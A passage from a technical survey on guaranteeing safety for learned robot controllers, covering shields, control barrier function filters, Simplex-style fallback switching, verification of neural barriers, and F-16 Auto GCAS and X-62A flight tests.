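Engineers can install a shield on either side of the policy's decision. In pre-shielding, the policy receives a list of permitted actions and chooses among them. In practice the algorithm sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), summed over the permitted actions b.

In post-shielding, the policy can choose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe ones. This requires no change to the network, so it suits a trained policy that nobody plans to retrain.

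During training, post-shielding can credit rewards to the wrong action. If the policy selects acceleration and the shield brakes instead, the reward for braking is treated as feedback on accelerating. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the robot carried out. In the design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps the replacement close to the policy's top choice.

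Könighofer and colleagues tested pre-shields on simulated drones that deliver packages on a grid. In the first experiment, a second drone shared the airspace, and the shield was designed on the assumption that this drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided, even in training, and learned the delivery task much faster than the unshielded drone. The unshielded drone had to learn to avoid collisions by having them, but it eventually did and reached a similar reward.

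The second experiment added wind, which had a 5% chance of pushing the drone one cell off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with risk thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly more distance. With a threshold of zero, it flew around them. Lower thresholds produced fewer violations, and the 3% and 5% shields led to faster learning and more reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield. These thresholds apply to each decision, not to a whole flight.

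Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the broadest comparison of methods. They tested three guards on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, with random disturbances of limited size. The first guard replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one, the second replaced it with the nearest safe one, as a barrier filter does, and the third allowed only safe actions to be chosen. They ran each guard with five learning algorithms and ten random starts per algorithm.

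The guarded policies never violated the safety limits, while the unguarded ones still did after training had converged. The theorem predicts zero violations when the simulator matches the theorem's model, so this result does more to confirm that the software works than to test the theorem's assumptions. The differences in performance are more informative. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward of the three guards and intervened least.

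*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports the opposite ranking, with pre-shielding doing better than post-shielding. A likely reason is that Krasowski and colleagues' method required the permitted continuous actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. If the safe actions lie mostly to one side, as when a robot near a wall may steer only left, such a box excludes many of them. Their comparison is therefore evidence against that restriction rather than against pre-shielding in general.

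The most useful finding for designers is that policies with either form of post-shielding earned more reward and needed fewer interventions when training deducted some reward each time the guard intervened. On average, they also did better than the unguarded policies. Crediting the reward to the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, helped when the guard chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it replaced actions at random.

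### Too many states, and states between the cells

The marking procedure takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of quantities it includes. The braking robot's model has two quantities, while a model of an arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint. With only ten values for each quantity, the arm's model has 10¹⁴ states, before including any people or objects. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, about a hundred thousand times fewer than this arm needs.

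Much of a task is irrelevant to safety, and engineers can leave it out of the shield's model. In Pacman, every coin doubles the number of states because it is either present or eaten, but the coins do not affect where the ghost can go. By leaving them out, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues were able to compute a shield for a model of just over 100,000 states. A delivery drone's shield can likewise ignore the destination. This only works if the omitted features are irrelevant to safety, so a wet floor, for example, has to stay in the model.

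Real robots also move through continuous space, which has infinitely many states. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* handles this by dividing the space into finitely many cells and approximating the transitions between them. To keep the guarantee, a shield must treat a whole cell as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. If a robot needs 0.375 m to stop, the entire cell from 0.25 m to 0.5 m from an obstacle counts as unsafe, which raises the required gap to 0.5 m. Smaller cells waste less space, but halving their width along all six dimensions of the quadrotor's state produces 64 times as many.

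Another approach replaces the grid with a formula, much as Mitsch and colleagues did for ground robots. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a model of a train that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. From this model it derives a check that accepts or rejects any proposed action, given the train's speed and position. The check works both for a choice between braking and accelerating and for a continuous range of commands. However, someone has to find a formula that the prover can verify.

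REVEL, a system that Anderson, Verma and colleagues published in 2020, automated part of that work. It maintains a neural network and a simpler symbolic controller, small enough to verify. In each round, the network learns to improve on the controller's behaviour, and a shield switches back to the controller whenever the network's action could take the robot out of the safe region. The system then fits a new symbolic controller to the improved behaviour and verifies it before the next round. It never has to verify the network itself, which would take a lot of computation to do repeatedly. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the safe region comes from a linear model that covers the worst case of the robot's true dynamics, so the shield has to be more cautious when those dynamics are more nonlinear.

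### Calling the shield only where it is needed

Even when engineers can compute a shield, it may be slow to consult. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this delay in a simple navigation task called Particle World. They trained more than 250 policies and kept the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, which by the 3/n rule excludes only collision rates above about 3%. A network verifier, a program that searches for inputs that make a network behave unsafely, then found such inputs for all five. In further runs, their collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62%.

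A shield reduced those rates to zero. It changed only 5–11% of the actions but had to check all of them, and computing time rose to 31–40 times that of the policy alone.

Corsi and colleagues therefore used the verifier to find where the shield could stay off. Their method splits the space of possible inputs into regions and samples each one for unsafe decisions. The verifier then examines the regions that appear safe. Where it proves that the network never makes an unsafe decision, the network can run without the shield. About 60,000 small regions remained in which the network might fail, so the method merges neighbouring ones into larger blocks that the robot can look up faster. These blocks may include some safe inputs, and running the shield on them takes extra time but does not weaken the guarantee.

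At run time the robot runs the shield only when its input falls inside one of these blocks. In Particle World this happened in 29–45% of steps, and the computing time fell to 13–22 times that of the policy alone. The preparation took about two hours per policy, nearly all of it for verification. In a second task, where a robot navigates an unknown arena, a full shield multiplied the computing time by about 4.5 and the selective one by 1.5–3.6. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier in this task to save time and relied on sampling alone, so the absolute guarantee does not apply there.

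The drawback is that the network has to be verified, and verified again each time the policy is retrained. Verifying a network is an NP-complete problem, so the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Verification works for the small networks in these tests, but a VLA contains a large language model, and Corsi and colleagues write that it is unclear how anyone could verify one. However, a VLA takes much longer than a small network to produce an action, so running the same shield at every step would add proportionally far less delay.

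## Barrier certificates and barrier filters

A shield needs a finite list of states, and for a seven-joint arm that list is too long to compute. A barrier function replaces the list with one formula, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. An engineer can prove safety by showing that h never drops below zero, without calculating where the robot will go.

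### Why the state cannot cross the edge

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, used such functions to prove the safety of systems that already have a controller. The state x then changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, w), where w is a disturbance. Their function is positive in unsafe states. With the signs reversed to match the convention here, a barrier certificate must satisfy three conditions:

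1. h < 0 in every unsafe state.
2. h ≥ 0 in every state in which the robot may start.
3. ḣ ≥ 0 in every state where h = 0, whatever the disturbance.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. It equals ∇h · f(x, w), where ∇h is the slope of h along each coordinate.

Because h changes continuously, a robot that starts inside the region can reach an unsafe state only by passing through h = 0 while h is falling. The third condition prevents h from falling at the edge of the region, though h may rise or fall freely inside it. Most other methods of the time had to compute every state the system could reach, which is hard when the dynamics are nonlinear.

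The theorem needs one more condition, that h has a non-zero slope where h = 0. For example, a cart rolls at a constant 1 m/s from x = −1 towards an obstacle at x = 1, with h = −x³. This function is positive at the start and negative at the obstacle. At x = 0, ḣ = −3x² = 0, so all three of the theorem's conditions hold, yet the cart hits the obstacle. Later definitions require the non-zero slope, including the one in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which puts a barrier filter on a VLA.

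### From a proof to a filter

A certificate assesses a controller that already exists, whereas a guard needs a rule for choosing commands. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, supplied one for robots whose dynamics have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command, f describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g describes the command's effect.

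Some earlier work required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe region. That is safe but too strict, because a robot that may never give up any margin can never move closer to a shelf. Ames and colleagues instead require

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, the robot may lose margin quickly. At the edge, it may lose none. If α(h) = γh, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so the margin can shrink by at most 63% in every 1/γ seconds and never reaches zero.

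The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one command within the motors' limits satisfies this condition. Ames and colleagues prove that a controller keeps the robot in the safe region if it always picks such a command and its commands do not change too abruptly from one state to the next.

The command appears in ḣ only as a linear term, so the condition is a linear inequality in u. At each step, the filter solves

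minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h) and the motor limits.

If the policy's command already satisfies the constraints, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the nearest command that does. Finding that command means solving a quadratic program, which computers do very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related programs have controlled a human-sized walking robot and scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 steps a second. Their own program balanced safety against a hand-written goal, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that the same method can filter any reference command. That includes the output of a neural network.

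### The braking robot under a barrier filter

The braking robot's margin, h = d − v²/2a with a = 3 m/s², can serve as its barrier function. If u is the commanded acceleration, the margin changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − (v/a)u.

With α(h) = h, the condition ḣ ≥ −h becomes

u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

At d = 1 m and v = 1.5 m/s, h is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 m, so u can be at most 3 × (0.625/1.5 − 1) = −1.75 m/s². If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter replaces it with braking at 1.75 m/s². If the policy outputs braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At the edge of the safe region, where h = 0, the limit is −3 m/s², which is full braking. The limit never falls below −3 m/s² inside the safe region, so the robot can always brake hard enough to meet it, and h is a valid control barrier function.

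The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = h, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s must start slowing 1.875 m from the obstacle, five times its stopping distance. With α(h) = 5h, it can wait until 0.675 m. Both versions protect the same safe region. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) seek this adjustability for industrial machines because filters based directly on an invariant safe set typically intervene only at its edge.

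### Why distance alone fails

If h is simply the distance d, then ḣ = −v, which doesn't contain the commanded acceleration. The condition becomes v ≤ d, and the robot's next command can't change whether it holds. At d = 1.6 m and v = 1.5 m/s it holds, so the filter allows full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 1.8 m/s with 1.435 m left, so the condition fails and the quadratic program has no solution. Ames and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that the filter permits either every command or none when the command is missing from ḣ.

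The plain distance does work if the robot takes velocity commands, since v is then the command. Wilkinson and colleagues treat a robot arm this way, with joint velocities as commands. Their guarantee holds for the real arm only if its motor controller follows those velocities closely enough. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s cannot drop to 1 m/s instantly, so this approach leaves the motor controller to deal with limited braking.

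A standard remedy, the high-order barrier function, includes the speed in the barrier. For the braking robot, it uses ψ = kd − v, where the designer chooses the gain k. The safe region is then v ≤ kd, and the command appears in ψ̇ = −kv − u. At the edge of this region, the robot must brake at kv or harder. A higher gain therefore lets the robot keep a smaller gap but requires harder braking. With k = 2 and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot must keep a gap of 0.75 m and brake at 3 m/s², the most it can deliver. With k = 4, the gap shrinks to 0.375 m, but the required braking rises to 6 m/s², which the robot cannot deliver. Ames and colleagues had their own construction for such cases, but it assumed unlimited motors, and in 2016 they called the design of barriers with motor limits an open question.

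### Finding a barrier function

The braking barrier came from a textbook formula for stopping distance. For machines with more complicated dynamics, engineers need other ways to find one.

Prajna and Jadbabaie use sum-of-squares programming to search for a barrier. They write the barrier as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, so that each condition requires some other polynomial never to be negative. Proving this is NP-hard in general, but it is much easier to look for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, which cannot be negative. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such a decomposition efficiently, so a successful search produces both the barrier and its proof.

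The method mostly suits robots whose dynamics are polynomial, and the number of coefficients in the barrier polynomial grows quickly with the number of state variables. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues mention a benchmark with two state variables for which this approach reportedly needs a barrier of at least degree six (*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, 2025). A general polynomial of that degree has 28 coefficients in two variables and 18,564 in the twelve variables that describe a quadrotor's position, orientation and motion.

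Reachability analysis instead computes the largest possible invariant safe set. For each state, it finds the smallest margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that the robot will have from then on if it acts as well as it can. Tayal and Nambi's safety critic estimates a discounted version of this value. On a grid, the computation starts with each state's current margin. It then repeatedly compares each state's value with the best value the robot can reach in one step, and keeps the smaller of the two. This procedure is the continuous counterpart of marking dangerous states for a shield. For the braking robot, it recovers the region d ≥ v²/2a.

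Like a shield, it also takes far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) computed the largest safe set for a simple vehicle on a grid with 81 points in each of three dimensions, about 531,000 in total. The same resolution in twelve dimensions would take about 8 × 10²² points.

Engineers can turn an invariant safe set into a barrier. Wabersich and colleagues do this for convex sets, which have no dents or holes. They calculate the factor by which the set would have to be scaled down around its centre to put the robot's state on its edge. This factor is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge of the original set, so subtracting it from 1 gives a barrier function.

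The fourth option is to train a neural network as the barrier. Bhave and Khound simulated an emergency manoeuvre from many starting states and labelled each state by whether the manoeuvre avoided the obstacle. They then trained a network to separate the two groups and penalised it wherever a sampled state violated the barrier condition. Other researchers train barriers on hazards that nobody has expressed as a formula.

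Their network uses the vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle, so a controller can apply it to each obstacle on a new map without retraining. This fails if the relative coordinates leave out something that affects the motion. For example, an aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can slow its climb only by cutting thrust and letting gravity act, while one approaching from above can slow its descent with its engine. Bhave and Khound trained one barrier without information about the direction of the obstacle. With that barrier, aircraft that started below the obstacle collided in 16 of the 65 cases where braking could have prevented a collision, compared with 5 for a barrier that had this information.

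They also compared the learned barrier with high-order barriers for the same simulated aircraft, starting each test with the aircraft moving quickly towards an obstacle. If a barrier classified the starting state as safe, any collision that followed violated its safety guarantee.

| Barrier | Starts accepted, of 288 | Collisions from accepted starts |
|---|---|---|
| High-order, gain 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
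| High-order, gain 1 | 24 | 0 |
| High-order, gain 2 | 138 | 26 |
| High-order, gain 4 | 235 | 84 |
| Learned | 70 | 0 |

The learned barrier was cautious, since braking alone could have prevented a collision from 148 of the 288 starts, but it accepted almost three times as many starts as the best collision-free high-order barrier. This advantage depends on the machine. For a simple vehicle that can accelerate in any direction, the high-order barrier with gain 4 accepted more starts than the learned barrier, again with no collisions from the starts it accepted.

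### Checking a neural barrier over a whole region

Training reduces violations only at the sampled states, and the network could still be wrong between them. A verifier has to show that every state x in a region satisfies

h(x) < 0 or max over u of ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Every state in the safe region must have an available command that meets the barrier condition. Since the command u enters this condition linearly, the best command always lies at a corner of the permitted range, so the verifier only has to try the corners.

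*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can check infinitely many states at once. The program takes a box of states and replaces each nonlinear operation in the expression being checked with straight lines that bound it from above and below. It combines these lines into a linear function that is never greater than the expression in that box. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is at a corner. If that value is positive, the condition holds everywhere in the box.

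The braking barrier is simple enough to check this way by hand. Take the box of states with d between 0.7 and 1 m and v between 1 and 1.5 m/s, and let the robot brake fully. The left-hand side of the condition is then

−v + v + d − v²/6.

Over this range, v² lies below the line 2.5v − 1.5, which meets it at both ends. The expression is therefore at least d − (2.5v − 1.5)/6. This bound is lowest at d = 0.7 and v = 1.5, where it equals 0.325, so the whole box passes. A cruder method that tracked only the range of each term would fail here. It would treat −v and +v as unrelated, allow their sum to be as low as −0.5, and give a bound of −0.175.

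Neural networks consist of many such operations. A common one, the ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. For inputs x between −1 and 2, its output is at least zero and at most ⅔(x + 1). The barrier condition also involves the slope of the network, so the verifier has to bound the slope in the same way.

If the bound for a box is negative, the condition may still hold, because the lines may be too loose. The verifier then splits the box in two and tries again, since straight lines fit a curve better over a shorter range. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time. Meanwhile, a separate search looks for a state that violates the condition. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

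### How far verification reaches

Vertovec and colleagues tested this approach on six systems with two to four state variables and proved the barrier condition for every state in all six. The proofs took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for two networks with two layers of 64 units each. The solver dReal, which works with the nonlinear formulas directly, needed 635 and 1,820 seconds for the same networks. For a larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, the approach took 145 seconds and dReal timed out.

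The number of state variables was a greater obstacle than the size of the network. For a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, the verifier examined about three million regions and took 36 minutes, although the network had only two layers of 64 units. The verifier ran on a modest graphics card, so better hardware would help, but each extra state variable multiplies the number of regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same difficulty for Lyapunov functions, which prove stability in much the same way that barriers prove safety. It describes a faster verifier but says that verification can still become intractable as state variables are added.

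Bhave and Khound's results from November 2026 show how small the boxes must be for the verifier to certify most of them. For the simple vehicle, they tested randomly placed boxes in a space of four relative coordinates. The verifier certified 35% of boxes with sides of 0.1 and 99.6% of boxes with sides of 0.00125. Covering the whole space with boxes of the smaller size would take at least hundreds of billions of them, so the result is a statistical estimate. For the planar aircraft, the verifier certified 97.2% of boxes a quarter as wide.

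For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the check covered only individual states. Near the edge of the safe region, the barrier condition held in more than 99.9% of sampled states overall and in 99.1% of those where the quadrotor wasn't rotating. In the remaining states, no available command satisfies the condition, and a quadrotor that passes close to many obstacles has many chances to enter such a state. None of the test flights did, but the tests don't prove that no flight will.

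Some methods reduce the work of verification by exploiting the structure of the network. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and *SEEV* (2024) enumerates the relevant linear pieces and checks each one exactly, along with the boundaries where they meet. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU network to be a valid certificate, so its algorithm can prove whether a candidate is valid or invalid.

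Training can also include the verification. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains networks on whole sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier is valid by construction once training succeeds. A small network was enough for a system with four state variables and linear dynamics, but the same network failed on a system with non-polynomial dynamics, even after 10,000 rounds of training. The required network size thus depended more on the dynamics than on the number of variables.

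### Conflicting constraints and limited motors

A robot usually has several things to avoid, and each adds a constraint to the quadratic program. The program may then have no solution, even if every barrier is valid on its own. In the braking example, the obstacle ahead requires an acceleration of at most −1.75 m/s². If a cart is following close behind, a second barrier might require at least −1 m/s² so that the cart does not run into the robot. The motors can meet either requirement on its own, but no acceleration meets both.

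*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect such conflicts in advance when both the dynamics and the safety conditions are linear. Its tests certify regions where the program always has a solution and identify conflicts that no choice of gain can remove. For nonlinear robots, designers often have to assume that the constraints are compatible. Bhave and Khound make this assumption, and the obstacle constraints conflicted at only one time step in 1,152 simulated quadrotor flights, on maps with at most four obstacles.

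When a conflict does occur, the software has to relax one of its requirements. Ames and colleagues keep the safety constraint fixed and let the program give up progress towards the goal. Bhave and Khound also allowed the quadrotor to exceed its tilt limit when it could not otherwise avoid an obstacle. It once tilted to 29.6°, slightly beyond the range in which they had checked the barrier, so even their statistical evidence did not apply there.

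Motor limits also weaken a barrier filter's ability to return a robot to the safe region after a disturbance pushes it out. Outside that region h is negative, so the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) requires h to rise, and Ames and colleagues prove that a robot which satisfies the condition returns to the safe region. But if the braking robot moves at 1.5 m/s with a margin of −0.1 m, the condition requires braking at 3.2 m/s², more than the robot can manage. Full braking only holds the margin at −0.1 m, so the robot hits the obstacle.

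A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from finishing its task. If the goal lies directly behind a round pillar, the policy steers straight at the pillar. The smallest safe change removes the forward motion and adds no sideways motion, so the robot stops in front of the pillar and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and cases where the filtered robot circles endlessly or drifts away.

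### Acting at intervals

The barrier theorem assumes that the command satisfies the condition at every instant. A real controller holds each command for a fixed time, and a command that was safe at the start of the interval may not be safe at the end.

The braking robot can fail in this way even with a perfect model. Suppose it stands still 1 cm from the obstacle. Since v = 0, ḣ = −v − (v/a)u is zero for every command, so the filter permits full acceleration. A filter that acted continuously would limit the acceleration once the robot gained a little speed, but a controller that holds its command for 0.1 s lets the robot travel up to 1.5 cm, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.24 m/s.

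One solution is to apply the condition to the state at the end of the interval. For a 0.1 s interval and α(h) = h, the next value of h must be at least 90% of the present one. In the example, this limits the acceleration to 0.19 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². But the next value of h depends on u² as well as u, so the constraint is no longer linear and the filter must solve a harder problem. Mitsch and colleagues avoided this difficulty for ground robots by building the delay into the model before starting the proof.

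Bhave and Khound measured the effect on their simulated quadrotor, which held each command for 0.05 seconds. They trained the barrier to keep the quadrotor at least 40 cm from every obstacle. In each set of 288 flights, h became negative at some point, and between one and seven flights entered the 40 cm margin, by up to 25 cm. To prevent collisions, they added a check that simulated each command one step ahead. One version also simulated 1.3 seconds of braking after that step. If the predicted h became negative, the controller tried more cautious commands and braked as a last resort.

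With either version of the check, none of 576 flights that started from rest ended in a collision, whereas five did without it. When Bhave and Khound kept the check but removed the barrier from the quadratic program, 10 of 288 flights ended in a collision under the longer check and 23 under the one-step version. They have no proof for the check or the braking routine, and 576 flights without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 0.5%.

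## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

Bhave and Khound's quadrotor braked as a last resort, but they had no proof that braking would always work. In the Simplex architecture, engineers prove that the last resort works. A monitor lets an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, run the robot, and switches to a simple, trusted controller while recovery is still possible.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. Foo's summary, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explains Sha's finding that dividing the effort between two separately built complex controllers can raise or lower reliability. It is more important to have a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions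 alone.

Before a robot's command takes effect, the monitor must check whether the fallback controller could still recover afterwards, because the motors act immediately and the command can't be redone. Sorting a list is easier because the work can be repeated. An untrusted routine sorts the list quickly, and if a short check finds the result out of order or incomplete, a slow but proven routine sorts it again.

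### The switching rule

For the braking robot, the fallback is full braking at a = 3 m/s². Let τ be the longest time that can pass between a check that leaves the policy in control and the moment when the brakes can act. It includes the wait for the next check, the computation and the response time of the brakes. In the worst case, the policy accelerates at A = 3 m/s² throughout. The robot then travels vτ + ½Aτ², reaches the speed v + Aτ and needs (v + Aτ)²/2a to stop. The monitor leaves the policy in control only if

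d > vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)²/2a.

If this condition holds at one check, the gap will still exceed the stopping distance when the brakes can next act, whatever the policy does in between. At the next check, either the condition holds again or the fallback starts braking while there is still room to stop. Repeating the argument at every check proves that the robot never hits the obstacle.

With τ = 0.1 s, this gives 0.705 m, the distance that Mitsch and colleagues' rule requires at 1.5 m/s. Longer delays require much more distance, partly because the robot can gain speed while it waits. The last column assumes that separate hardware limits the speed to 1.5 m/s.

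| Delay τ | Gap needed at 1.5 m/s | Gap needed with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.375 m | 0.375 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.705 m | 0.525 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.095 m | 0.675 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.625 m | 1.125 m |

The designers also have to decide when to return control to the policy. Suppose the fallback takes over at a gap of 0.705 m and brakes for 0.1 s. The robot is then 0.57 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.2 m/s, a speed at which the rule requires only 0.51 m. If the policy regains control at once, it can accelerate again and trigger another switch 0.1 s later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) warns that this repeated switching, or chatter, can wear out actuators. One remedy is to latch the fallback, which keeps it in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the robot coming to a stop. A barrier filter avoids the problem by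 changing commands gradually.

### What engineers verify in place of the network

Like the proofs for shields and barrier filters, this proof holds for any policy whose commands cannot exceed the motors' limits. Hobbs and colleagues point out that designers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. They still advise against relying on the guard alone and say that designers also need some confidence in the main controller.

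The safety guarantee depends on the fallback and its recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot out of the unsafe set. This region is often smaller than the largest possible invariant safe set. For example, a robot may be able to swerve around an obstacle, but if its fallback can only brake, it must switch while there is still room to stop. If engineers overestimate the recoverable region, the monitor will sometimes switch too late for the fallback to recover.

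Engineers can calculate the region in advance, as in the braking formula, or let the robot test individual states as it moves. In the second method, the computer predicts the state the policy's command would produce and simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated robot avoids the unsafe set and ends in a backup set, a small region where the robot can stay safely forever. For the braking robot, the backup set contains every state in which it is stopped clear of the obstacle. From 1.8 m/s the robot reaches that set in 0.6 s, so a 0.6 s simulation is enough to show that it can stay safe indefinitely.

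This makes the method practical for machines whose recoverable region is too complicated to calculate, but it depends on an accurate forecast. Hobbs and colleagues note that errors can grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation also tests only separate moments, so a strict proof needs extra margin to cover the time between them.

The fallback controller does not need to be verified if the robot checks each manoeuvre the controller proposes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which even a neural network can suggest escape routes. If the network fails to find a new one, the robot follows the last route that passed the check until it reaches the backup set. The proof then depends on the checker, the backup set and how accurately the robot can follow the stored route.

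Without such a checker, the only evidence that a learned fallback is safe comes from tests. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, protected frozen neural policies with a learned critic that estimates risk and a learned recovery policy that takes over when collision risk is high. For a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, collisions fell from 70% of runs to none in 100 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a large maze, the collision rate fell only from 65% to 41%. The critic can miss a danger, and there is no proof that the recovery policy will succeed once it has control.

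### The automatic pull-up in the F-16

The best-known fallback system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, mainly to save pilots who pass out or become disoriented. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

The system uses the aircraft's position, a model of its performance and a stored terrain map to predict the aircraft's path if a recovery began now. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor was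 shouting at him over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS began the recovery. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. To find out how late a recovery must start to avoid annoying them, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided to count a recovery as free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

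At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. The buffers for errors in the map, the navigation and the performance model must all fit within that distance, or the system will interrupt pilots who are in control. Designers of a warehouse robot can add margin more freely because there is no pilot to switch off the guard, although an operator might switch it off if the robot keeps stopping.

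The requirements also rule out automatic recovery during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a supporting subsystem has failed, so any guarantee has to exclude those conditions. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

On an undated page, AFRL counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The counts are good evidence that a simple fallback can work in an emergency, but they don't give a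 failure rate because they omit cases where the system should have acted and did not.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified for testing flight controls. Machine-learning agents have flown it while a system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and that its core stayed the same when the aircraft received the hardware for machine learning.

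The learned software, by contrast, kept changing. The team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Such frequent changes are practical when the guard does not depend on how the policy works. The flights included dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

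AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights. This reverses the roles in Auto GCAS, where software backs up a human pilot. A trained pilot can handle situations that no designer listed, but nobody can prove a recoverable region for a human pilot. The flights are therefore evidence about a layered test procedure, not a test of a Simplex theorem. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, also reported some differences between the agents' behaviour in simulation and in the air.

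In September 2024, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) tested a more formal guard on the same aircraft, but with a human pilot at the controls. The system blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to satisfy a barrier condition. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. If the tests were independent, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

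*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a formal guard to protect a neural network controller, trained by reinforcement learning, in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. The researchers designed the guard with a simpler model of the aircraft and tuned the guard's parameters to prevent violations in the detailed one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an earlier plan for real flights that also put a neural network under an automatic guard, but kept a safety pilot ready to take over at any time.

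Humans still supervise such flights. In July 2026 the Air Force began testing F-16s with a kit that lets AI agents fly them. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes the tests as having a human "on the loop", meaning a person who supervises and can intervene.

### A standard for guarded aircraft software

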